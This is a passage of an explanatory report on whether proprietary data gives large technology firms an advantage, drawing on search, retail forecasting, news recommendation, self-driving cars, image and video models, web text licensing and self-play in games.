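The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on queries, rankings, clicks and views. Regulators do not have to prove a monopoly case first. Google began offering such a dataset in March 2024, but there was little demand for it.

*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google included a query in the data it offered rivals only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, this rule removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Google released the data once a quarter, so the records were four and a half months old on average when they arrived. The Cliqz experiment suggests that a small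 engine can do without the part of the data Google was offering.

The Commission's decision of July 2026 replaced Google's method. Google must delete identifying details and drop queries that are very long or contain rare terms such as full names and street addresses. Each user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Rivals should now receive unusual combinations of ordinary words, but they will still miss some rare queries, such as searches for an obscure person or street.

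Rivals can get the data as soon as a week after the search, for up to five years, at a price based on Google's cost of sharing it. To qualify, a search engine needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. Recipients, including chatbots that qualify, may not use the data to train a general-purpose model or to systematically copy Google's results.

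Google says the decision puts the privacy of millions of Europeans at risk. DuckDuckGo complains that recipients must pass outside audits, while nobody independent will check the filters and costs that Google reports. The value of the data depends heavily on those filters, since a slightly stricter one could remove many rare queries again. According to PPC Land, Bing and DuckDuckGo can already handle the data, but the smaller engines Ecosia and Qwant would first have to build systems to do so.

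### At what volume the returns flatten

The returns from more data diminish separately for each query. A new query on a large engine gets most of its improvement from roughly its first thousand clicks, and after that each further point of improvement takes thousands more searches. Common queries pass that level on Bing as well as on Google, and for the most popular ones even the small engine Cliqz had more data than it needed. Queries that only a few people type each year never reach it on any engine. More data still improves results for these rare queries, but only slightly and mostly through data from similar queries.

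Search therefore supports the view that data gives large firms their advantage over small entrants. Cliqz could not match Google on rare queries, and it could not have rented the missing click data. The evidence is much weaker for Bing, which probably already has enough data to get most of the benefit. Bing also has a rich owner, so a lack of data or computing power doesn't seem to explain why so few people use it.

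Europe may soon provide a better test. If smaller engines start giving much better answers to unusual queries after January 2027 and still gain few users, that would suggest that something other than data kept people on Google.

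## Does more data keep improving forecasts, recommendations and driving?

In web search, extra data soon stops improving results for common queries but keeps helping a little with rare ones. Other products collect different kinds of data. A shop's sales records grow as it adds products and as time passes, a news site gathers data from each reader's visits, and a carmaker can record the driving of people who buy its cars. Economists have measured the returns to extra data for a shop and a news site. For cars, the best available evidence is a comparison between two companies that differ in many other ways.

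### Amazon's sales forecasts

Amazon has to predict how much of each product it will sell so that it neither runs out nor fills its warehouses with things nobody wants. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied how the accuracy of these forecasts changes with the amount of sales data. The data can grow in two ways. Amazon can add products (N), or it can go on selling the same ones, which gives each product a longer sales history (T). Statistical theory suggests that both should help, with forecast errors shrinking roughly in line with

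1/√N + 1/√T

In practice, forecasts improved as histories got longer, but adding products made almost no difference.

The formula may explain this. Suppose both terms carry equal weight and a shop has 10,000 products with 100 weeks of sales each. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.10, so the sum is 0.11. Expanding to a million products lowers the sum only to 0.101, while quadrupling the history to 400 weeks lowers it to 0.06. A shop that already sells thousands of products would therefore gain little from adding more.

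An entrant can narrow the gap in forecasting because a large firm can't build up a sales history any faster than a small one. If extra products improved forecasts, Amazon's range would help it predict sales of everything it sells, and a smaller shop could never catch up. Suppose Amazon has sold a coffee maker for nine years when a rival starts selling it. After the rival's first year, the part of its forecast error that depends on the length of the history is 3.2 times Amazon's. After five years it is 1.7 times Amazon's. When the manufacturer brings out a new model, both shops start with no history for it.

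The study may understate Amazon's advantage, because neither N nor T measures the number of customers. A shop that sells 5,000 coffee makers a week has a much steadier record than one that sells five, whose sales depend mostly on chance. Bajari and colleagues also warned that they may not have identified the causal effect of longer histories. Products that stay on sale for years may simply have steadier demand. Bajari also worked for Amazon, which benefits from evidence that its size gives it little advantage.

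### An editor against an algorithm

A shop can forecast sales without knowing anything about individual customers, but a recommendation depends on the reader. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) tested how much a news site needs to know about each reader, using a large German outlet with more than 20 million visitors a month. From December 2017 to May 2018, the experiment randomly assigned either an editor or an algorithm to pick the fourth story each time someone opened the homepage.

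The editor's choice was the same for everyone. The algorithm, which Google engineers had developed for Google News, picked from the 80 or so stories that editors had put on the homepage. It combined what was popular at that moment with what each reader had clicked on before. For new readers, it could use only other people's clicks.

Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same reader and found that the algorithm raised clicks on the fourth story by about 4% on average. The effect differed greatly between new and regular readers.

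| Reader's earlier visits | Clicks on the algorithm's choice, compared with the editor's |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Fewer |
| About 5 | Starting to pull ahead |
| 50 | 18.5% more |
| More than 50 | About the same gain as at 50 |

Some readers had visited more than 1,000 times, so the flat part of the curve is long. Someone who reads the site every day reaches 50 visits in about seven weeks, so a rival site would need only a couple of months of daily visits to learn nearly everything useful about a reader's tastes. It could rely on an editor until then.

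For the first six days of January 2018, a programming mistake made the system keep looking for personal data from 2017, so it loaded nothing new. The algorithm's choices got 11% fewer clicks than the editor's, and its performance worsened each day. It held up better for readers with a long history, so old data helped somewhat, but the site needed a constant supply of new clicks to outperform its editor.

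Claussen and colleagues found that, among people who had visited only a few times, the algorithm did better after days with more visitors, but only for those whose reading habits were close to the average. The estimated effect, a 6.6% rise in engagement from a 1% bigger audience, is suspiciously large because daily visitors ranged from about 430,000 to 750,000, and an effect of that size could not hold across the whole range. Busy days also tend to be days with big news, which could affect the comparison.

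The experiment also identified an advantage of size unrelated to data. If the whole homepage gained as much as the fourth story, the outlet would earn about $18,000 more a month from advertising, and a data scientist to run the system would cost about $7,200. An outlet with fewer than 47.5 million clicks a month would lose money, and about half of Germany's 50 largest news sites fall below that level. Smaller sites might have enough data about their regular readers but too few readers to cover the cost of using it.

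### Films and short videos

Netflix has collected viewing records for years, so its recommendations can help show how much a large archive is worth. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that people would watch about 12% less if Netflix ranked titles by popularity alone. They would watch about 4% less if it used matrix factorization, an older method that infers each viewer's tastes from patterns in many people's viewing histories. Personal records and an old method can therefore provide about two-thirds of the current system's gain over a popularity list. The rest presumably comes mostly from better algorithms, though the current system may also use kinds of data that the older one cannot.

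Social media depends even more on personal data. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), researchers switched off personalised ranking for some users of a platform the paper calls TipTop, and those users spent 35% less time there in the first month. Both studies measure the value of personalisation, but neither varied how much data the system had, so they don't show how much a tenfold increase in viewing records would add.

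Zhang (2026) describes an experiment that changed the data reaching an algorithm. A short-video platform showed people sleep reminders, hoping to reduce late-night viewing. The campaign altered at most 0.25% of recommendations, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. People liked the promoted videos far more than the algorithm had predicted, so it began recommending more of them. Ordinary use would not have revealed this, because people can only respond to the videos a platform shows them.

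A platform can have an enormous number of records and still lack the ones that would most improve its recommendations. More records of the same kind would not help much. A smaller platform could collect the missing records by showing people things outside their usual tastes, though this might annoy them.

### Tesla and Waymo

The argument that data gives large firms their advantage should be stronger for self-driving cars than for news or films, because rare situations matter so much on the road. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars and had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software in the third quarter of 2026, according to Su Yang's Tencent Technology report on Tesla's results (2026). The software drives the car, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over.

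Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a far smaller fleet than Tesla but runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its cars use laser sensors, radar, cameras and detailed maps, while Tesla mainly uses cameras. Waymo also relies heavily on simulation.

Tesla's customers have probably driven many more supervised miles than Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. In Europe, where Tesla's software reached customers only recently, more than 100,000 users have driven over 160 million kilometres with it, or about 1,000 miles each. If all 1.74 million subscribers drove that much, they would cover about 1.7 billion miles, more than six times Waymo's driverless miles since 2020.

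| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Total driverless miles | Nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026 | 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Driverless miles per week | 558,000 in its best week up to late October 2026 | 3.9 million on average from April to June 2026 |
| Use without a human driver | Robotaxis; customers' cars still need supervision | Robotaxis in 14 cities by September 2026 |

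Waymo has a smaller fleet than Tesla but leads by a wide margin in driving without a person. It offers driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California, it completed more than 1.5 million of them in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla has promised customers unsupervised driving next year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

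Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He cited a chart showing that in Austin, Texas, Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in a week and Waymo 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that the chart compares Tesla's latest and best week with Waymo's average for the spring. Nationwide, Waymo still drove about seven times as far as Tesla.

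Tesla's unsupervised mileage is growing very fast, though. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that milestone in early September, and the total had nearly doubled by the end of the month. At 10% growth a week, Tesla would reach Waymo's spring mileage in about five months. If it did so without laser sensors and with a good safety record, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that data is the deciding factor.

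### What the safety figures show

After adjusting for the streets its cars use most, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers in the areas where it operates, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The 95% figure amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company did the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that US regulators require and publishes enough detail for others to check the results. Some human crashes go unreported to police, and Waymo does not correct for this in the serious-injury comparison, so the 95% figure may understate its advantage.

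There is no similar evidence for Tesla's robotaxis. They had 14 crashes in their first eight months in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and Fortune (2026) puts the rate at about one per 57,000 miles. The cars had human safety monitors at the start of this period. These figures cannot be compared directly with ordinary accident statistics, because companies must report even slight contact between a robotaxi and another vehicle, while people often don't report minor bumps.

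Tesla's driverless mileage is also too low to estimate its rate of serious crashes. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, people would have about 0.4 serious crashes in two million miles, so Tesla could have none over that distance and still be no safer than a human driver.

Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40–69% fewer major collisions under supervised driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. A person was watching the road while the software drove, so the figure reflects the performance of both. People may also use the software mainly when driving is easy.

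Comparing the companies cannot show how much of Waymo's lead comes from its sensors, maps, simulation or the kind of data it collects. Waymo also had a head start in driverless service and chooses where its cars may go. Supervised miles show when a person decided to take over. Each driverless mile may be far more useful because it shows what happens when nobody can, and Waymo has over a hundred times as many driverless miles. To isolate the effect of data, a company would have to train the same software on different shares of its driving records and test every version on the same roads, much as Klein and colleagues did with Cliqz's click data.

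Still, Tesla's very large fleet of customers' cars has not been enough to give it the lead in driverless service, which weakens the simplest form of the argument for data.

### When extra data keeps its value

A large fleet or user base is useful for learning about rare events when similar events happen again. Suppose a particular kind of road hazard occurs once every 10 million miles. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would encounter it about every two and a half weeks, while Tesla's robotaxis, even at the pace of their best week, would encounter it every 18 weeks. Tesla's customers would encounter it much more often, but the company benefits only if their cars record it well enough to learn from.

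Firms can learn much less from events that never repeat. In the German experiment, the algorithm performed less well relative to the editor on days with surprising news, such as developments in the 2018 talks to form a government or unexpected Olympic medals. Earlier clicks were little help on those days, while editors could judge that a story was important before anyone had clicked on it.

When tastes change quickly, new data is more valuable than old data. McCombs School of Business' *To Engage Video Viewers, Make More Personal Recommendations* describes this problem for short videos, where platforms often have few reactions from each viewer and next month's videos may be quite unlike this month's. An incumbent with many current users benefits from this, but only while those users stay. Sales histories for ordinary household products probably stay useful for longer, which protects an established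 shop for longer but also lets a new competitor build up its own history over time.

Data about one user mostly produces what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning, which helps a firm keep its customers but not win new ones. The news site's gains were largely of this kind. Personal data can also be useful in modest amounts. Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn English, added personalised recommendations to one section. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports a trial with 7,750 students in which use of that section rose by 60% and use of the whole app by 14%.

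Even a large platform has data on only part of a person's life. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) tested an AI agent that recommended YouTube videos outside people's known interests. When the agent had only their YouTube histories, people wanted to watch 45.3% of the videos it suggested. The share rose to 58.3% when it could also use their Google searches, Amazon orders and Twitter activity. The demonstration was small, but it suggests that a newcomer could partly make up for lacking a platform's records if its users brought their own data from elsewhere.

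## Do large firms own data that others cannot get? Images, text and games

Search engines, shops and carmakers learn from records of their own customers, which rivals cannot easily get. Programs that recognise photographs, write text or play board games mostly learn from data that anyone can copy or a computer can generate. The argument that proprietary data gives large firms their advantage looks weakest in these fields, unless those firms hold data that the public collections lack.

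### ImageNet and two graphics cards

In 2012, three researchers from the University of Toronto won the main image recognition contest with public data and two graphics cards. Every team trained on the same 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, taken from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs that people had labelled by hand. A program could make five guesses about each new photograph. The Toronto program missed the right answer 15% of the time and the runner-up 26%, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

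*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning network, now known as AlexNet. The network had 60 million parameters, or 50 for each training photograph, so it could easily have memorised the photographs instead of learning what cats and trucks generally look like. The team reduced this risk by adding shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph and by switching off random parts of the network during training. Training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards.

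AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition because its three researchers had a method the other teams lacked. Every team had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, so neither data nor compute explains the win. The other teams soon copied the method, and Google bought the researchers' company in 2013.

### Google's 300 million photographs

Google also had far more photographs than ImageNet. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used 300 million from a private collection related to the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm labelled them using web text, links between pages and feedback from users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong.

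They trained a network on these photographs and then trained it further on public data for each of four tasks. The table compares its scores, out of 100, with those of the same network trained only on public data.

| Task | Public data only | Google's photographs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in an ImageNet photograph | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Finding and boxing objects in everyday scenes | 34.3 | 37.4 |
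| Outlining objects pixel by pixel | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints | 62.4 | 64.4 |

When Google trained a network on 250 times as many photographs, its mistakes on ImageNet fell by about 8%. The learning curve Baidu's researchers measured for photographs would predict a far larger drop, about four-fifths of the reducible error. But they added photographs of the same kind with equally good labels, and chose the best model size each time. Google's photographs had different categories from ImageNet's and many wrong labels, and the network's size stayed fixed.

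Sun and colleagues also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million photographs. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. A rival with a tenth of Google's photographs would therefore have trailed by about the same number of points, however large both collections grew.

The photographs were of little use without a lot of computing. After 1.3 passes through them, the network scored 35.0 at finding objects, hardly better than the 34.5 it reached after full training on ImageNet. After four passes it scored 36.8. Those four passes took 50 graphics cards two months, and a full training schedule would have had about ten passes. Larger networks also gained more, from 1.9 points for the smallest tested to 3 points for the largest. A university that had obtained the photographs in 2017 would probably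 have got little out of them.

Facebook also had such a collection, in the photographs on Instagram, which it owned. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, a 2021 review, describes the same logarithmic pattern in research that used these photographs. In both cases, the size of the network seemed to limit the gain.

Google's collection later grew from 300 million photographs to nearly 3 billion. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that a model trained on the larger set did better than one trained on the smaller set, even before either had seen 300 million photographs. Neither model had yet seen a photograph twice, so the number of photographs cannot explain the difference. Better labels or more variety might, and Google could improve both with its own records.

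### A public copy of a private collection

OpenAI's CLIP model, released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the web instead of from labeled pictures. It could sort photographs into ImageNet's categories with 76.2% accuracy without having trained on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI published the model but kept the pictures private. Google's researchers trained similar models on private collections of 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion pairs.

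LAION, a volunteer group, set out to build a public equivalent. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image. They used OpenAI's published CLIP model to measure how well each image matched its text and discarded about 90% of 50 billion images. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.3 billion had English text.

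LAION collected its data cheaply, using about 300 small rented machines that could each process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that speed, 50 billion links take four to six months.

Models trained on 400 million of LAION's image-text pairs matched or came close to OpenAI's, so a group with no users of its own had replaced a private collection within two years. By then, computing power was harder to get than images. LAION still relied on an OpenAI model to filter the pairs and on a German supercomputer to train the models.

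The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of LAION's collection. Google also used some of LAION's collection, alongside its own pictures, to train its image generator, Imagen, which suggests that Google's private collections had not made public data redundant.

Public collections can disappear, though. LAION withdrew this one in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The collection also contains only links to pictures, so people who download the pictures later get fewer of them as pages go offline.

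### YouTube and the video models

YouTube might be an exception. It said in 2025 that people had uploaded more than 20 billion videos, and no free archive comes close. Evans argued that Google's data mostly improves Google's own products, but a model that generates video could learn from almost anything on YouTube.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train generative models on them without payment. YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue, DW reports.

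If exclusive access to YouTube were decisive, Google's video models should lead by a wide margin. On Arena (2026), a website where people compare two models' outputs without knowing which model made them, Google was in the top three places in March 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba had overtaken it by the May ranking, but Google was first again on 1 December. The table gives each leading company's best text-to-video score.

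| 2026 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Google, 1,381 | OpenAI, 1,367 | xAI, 1,358 |
| 12 May | ByteDance, 1,457 | Alibaba, 1,435 | Google, 1,372 |
| 1 December | Google, 1,541 | Kuaishou, 1,505 | ByteDance and xAI, 1,487 |

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so Google's 36-point lead over Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 in December means people would prefer Google's video about 55% of the time. In May, they would have preferred ByteDance's video to Google's about 62% of the time. ByteDance and Alibaba were also tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in mid-2026, with Google's Veo 3.1 in fourth.

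The rankings are consistent with a weaker version of the data argument, that owning some large video platform helps, even if YouTube gives Google no special lead over other platform owners. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, Kuaishou runs another large short-video app, and Alibaba owns the streaming site Youku.

MiniMax doesn't fit that version. It has no comparable platform and far less compute than the largest American developers, but its H3 is the best open-weight model in Arena's December ranking. H3's score is 95% of the leader's, but people would still prefer Google's video about 60% of the time. In an October test of models that turn a picture into a video, H3 scored 71.46 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash 67.38, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Google's model scored zero on some items because of limits on length, content and showing real people, so the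 test probably understates its ability.

YouTube's rules have not kept rivals out completely. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in 2025, accusing it of copying their films. Developers that follow the rules, or that courts can easily reach, may be at a disadvantage against those that ignore the rules.

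Money also matters. Kuaishou's Kling business raised 19.8 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) from outside investors in November 2026, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that OpenAI, which had more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, had meanwhile retreated from video. A lack of chips or money does not obviously explain OpenAI's retreat.

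### How the web closed

The early large language models learned mostly from the open web. Common Crawl has been archiving web pages since 2008, and each of its recent snapshots covers about 3 billion pages. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a text mixture that was 60% filtered Common Crawl, and most of the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. In 2023 Meta trained its first LLaMA models only on publicly available text. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was 13 times larger.

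Websites then began to restrict crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. Most use a file called robots.txt, which asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, studied C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that in a single year, the sites behind about 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources had fully restricted AI crawlers.

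A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but in July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. About a fifth of all websites use its services.

These blocks mainly affect new pages. A developer that copied a news site in 2022 still has its articles, and a newcomer can get many of the same ones from old snapshots of Common Crawl, but neither can freely collect what the site published last week. The blocks therefore matter more for a chatbot that answers questions about current events than for one that only needs to learn English.

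Google is in a better position than other developers because a publisher that blocks its search crawler loses visitors from search. The Commission is also examining whether Google gave itself an unfair advantage by using publishers' text for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. According to Fortune (2025), regulators are concerned that Google does this without paying publishers or letting them opt out. As in the YouTube case, Google gets material on terms that no AI startup could obtain.

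### Licences and lawsuits

Other developers began paying for data. In 2024, Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts, and News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Developers now also buy private business records.

American courts have given mixed rulings on training models on other people's text. In June 2025, a federal judge in California decided that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but that it had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models hurt their sales, but he wrote that training on protected books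 without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

An earlier ruling protected an incumbent's data directly. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had used editorial notes from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a competing research tool. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's main defence, fair use. Ross had closed four years before, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

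A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. If other courts follow the ruling, developers will have to pay for some text or prove that their models cannot reproduce it.

### Whether paid text favours rich firms

Paying for text costs the leading developers little compared with compute. The News Corp licence costs OpenAI $50 million a year, about 0.1% of what it committed to spend on compute in 2026, so fifty deals of that size would cost about 5%. Anthropic's settlement equals about two weeks of compute at the rate it was paying in the third quarter of 2026. But a startup that has raised $20 million cannot afford a $50 million licence, and a university laboratory has less money than the startup.

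Paying for text licences widens the gap between rich and poor developers, but it doesn't give one rich developer an advantage over another unless the licence is exclusive. Reddit, for example, sold both Google and OpenAI access to its data. This suggests that access to licensed text depends mostly on money. Firms that can afford the compute for a frontier model can also afford the licences, and the licences alone would be of little use to other firms.

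The advantage from paid text may also be small. Under the corrected scaling formula, adding 1% more text of average quality reduces the data term of a model's loss by less than 0.4%, and a newspaper's archive is far less than 1% of a modern training set. Developers presumably pay for accuracy, recent facts and protection from lawsuits, which the formula doesn't measure. How a developer filters the text it already has may matter more than the text it buys.

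Buying and scanning second-hand books remains a cheap, legal way to get text if other courts agree with the first California ruling. At $10 each, a million books would cost $10 million plus the cost of scanning, which is a lot for a university but very little for a company that trains frontier models. The pirated copies cost Anthropic about 300 times as much per book.

### AlphaGo and games without human data

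In board games, a developer can do without human data. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, did learn from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained it to predict strong players' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. The roughly 160,000 human games came from a public Go server, so Google had no advantage even in the human data. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

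AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules and started it with random moves. For each position, a neural network estimates the probability of each possible move, p, and who will win, v. Before each move, the program uses the network to simulate 1,600 continuations, which gives better move probabilities, π, than p. The program uses π to choose its moves until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

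Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large, and c sets the strength of this penalty. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for training the next network, so nobody has to label the data.

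*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The table gives the results of both programs' 100-game matches.

| Program | Games against itself | Training time | Opponent | Won–drawn–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
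| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | 3 days | The version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–0–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60–0–40 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win was partly due to its better design, so the score overstates what DeepMind gained by dropping human data. When the researchers trained different network designs on the same games, two design changes each added about 600 rating points. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three-quarters of games.

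Two other comparisons are fairer. The team trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started with human games and some hand-designed features. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online but lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Human games seem to have given the programs a head start of less than a day, and they may have taught them human habits that held them back.

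The chess result was more controversial, because critics thought the match settings put Stockfish at a disadvantage. In a longer match in 2018, under conditions closer to a normal tournament, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

### What self-play costs

Training through self-play used far more chips than playing a match. AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) to play, compared with 48 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. To train AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train its networks, so nearly 99% of the chips were generating data.

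A laboratory with ten of the older chips would have needed about six months to generate as many chess games as DeepMind did, and nearly two years to generate as many Go games. It would have known the same rules as DeepMind, and nobody could have kept any data from it, but it would have lacked the computing power to generate the games as quickly. When a perfect simulator is available, a firm with more compute can generate more data in the same time.

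This lead did not last either. Volunteers copied the published method, spread the self-play over their own graphics cards, and produced Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer chess championship in 2019.

### Proofs, programs and the limits of simulation

A board game is an unusually good source of data because its rules are exact, a computer can play it very fast, and the winner is clear. Mathematics and programming share some of these features. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof, and automatic tests can compare a program's output with the right answer. A model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass.

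Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early example, used AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in Lean. AlphaProof and a geometry program trained on computer-generated examples together scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal.

DeepSeek did something similar with R1-Zero, a language model that preceded R1. It trained the model on problems with checkable answers and gave it no human examples of how to reason. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

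Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, language models first learn from human text. R1-Zero began as a model already trained on an enormous amount of it, and without that training, random guessing would almost never have produced a correct solution to reward. Compute replaced the expensive examples of people working through problems, but it did not replace the text. Someone also has to supply the problems and write the tests that check the answers, and weak tests may reward a program that passes them without doing what its users need.

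For most work, no program can reliably score the result. A developer who wants to know whether a legal strategy was wise or a patient felt reassured has to ask people or wait for the outcome. Driving is an intermediate case. A simulator can get the physics of braking nearly right, but it also has to show how a cyclist reacts to a car that edges forward. The developer needs recordings of real cyclists for that, so Waymo's road data stays useful however many miles the company simulates.

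## How much of recent progress came from data, compute and algorithms?

In board games, a firm with enough chips could generate all the data it needed. Language models still learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers have improved that text, their methods and their computing power at the same time. A model from 2026 differs from GPT-3 in all three, so we can't tell from its better scores which helped most. Researchers have tried to separate the three by comparing published models statistically and by training small models in controlled experiments. Since November 2026 they have also had OpenAI's measurements.

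### Measuring a compute multiplier

To measure how much a new method helps, researchers train the old model several times with increasing amounts of compute and plot the score each run reaches. They then train the new model and use the plot to find how much compute the old one needs to match its score. The multiplier is the old model's compute divided by the new one's. On a test of English and French translation, for example, a transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 model with 1/61 of the compute, so its multiplier was 61.

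A small algorithmic improvement can match the effect of a large increase in compute, because models improve slowly as compute grows. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching to the transformer lowers a language model's reducible loss by about 5%. A developer would need roughly ten times as much compute to get the same reduction from compute alone.

### Estimates from published models

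The same study used over 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. It fitted the scaling formula to these results, with an extra term that lets each parameter and token count for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, although plausible values run from about two to 22 months. From 2014 to 2023, this made a given amount of compute around 22,000 times as effective, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

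The study also compared pairs of models and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. Scaling here includes data, because training on more text uses more compute, so these figures are not strong evidence that compute matters most. The table shows three of the comparisons.

| Models compared | Larger model | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 model to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
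| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| 2018 transformer to Gopher | 62% | 25% | 13% |

The last column combines the effects of better algorithms and cleaner text, because the statistics cannot separate them. The study therefore counts the quantity of data as compute and the quality of data as algorithms, and has no separate estimate for data.

It also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given time. Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, later wrote for Epoch AI that this is clearly false, since some laboratories have better methods and data than others. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high. The method therefore leaves out the differences between developers, which decide who has an advantage.

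Ho's best guess is now that better software, including post-training, cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to 50-fold. He finds his own figure suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer one a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. He suggests that some methods may save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, or that much of the gain may come from better data.

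### Methods that pay off at scale

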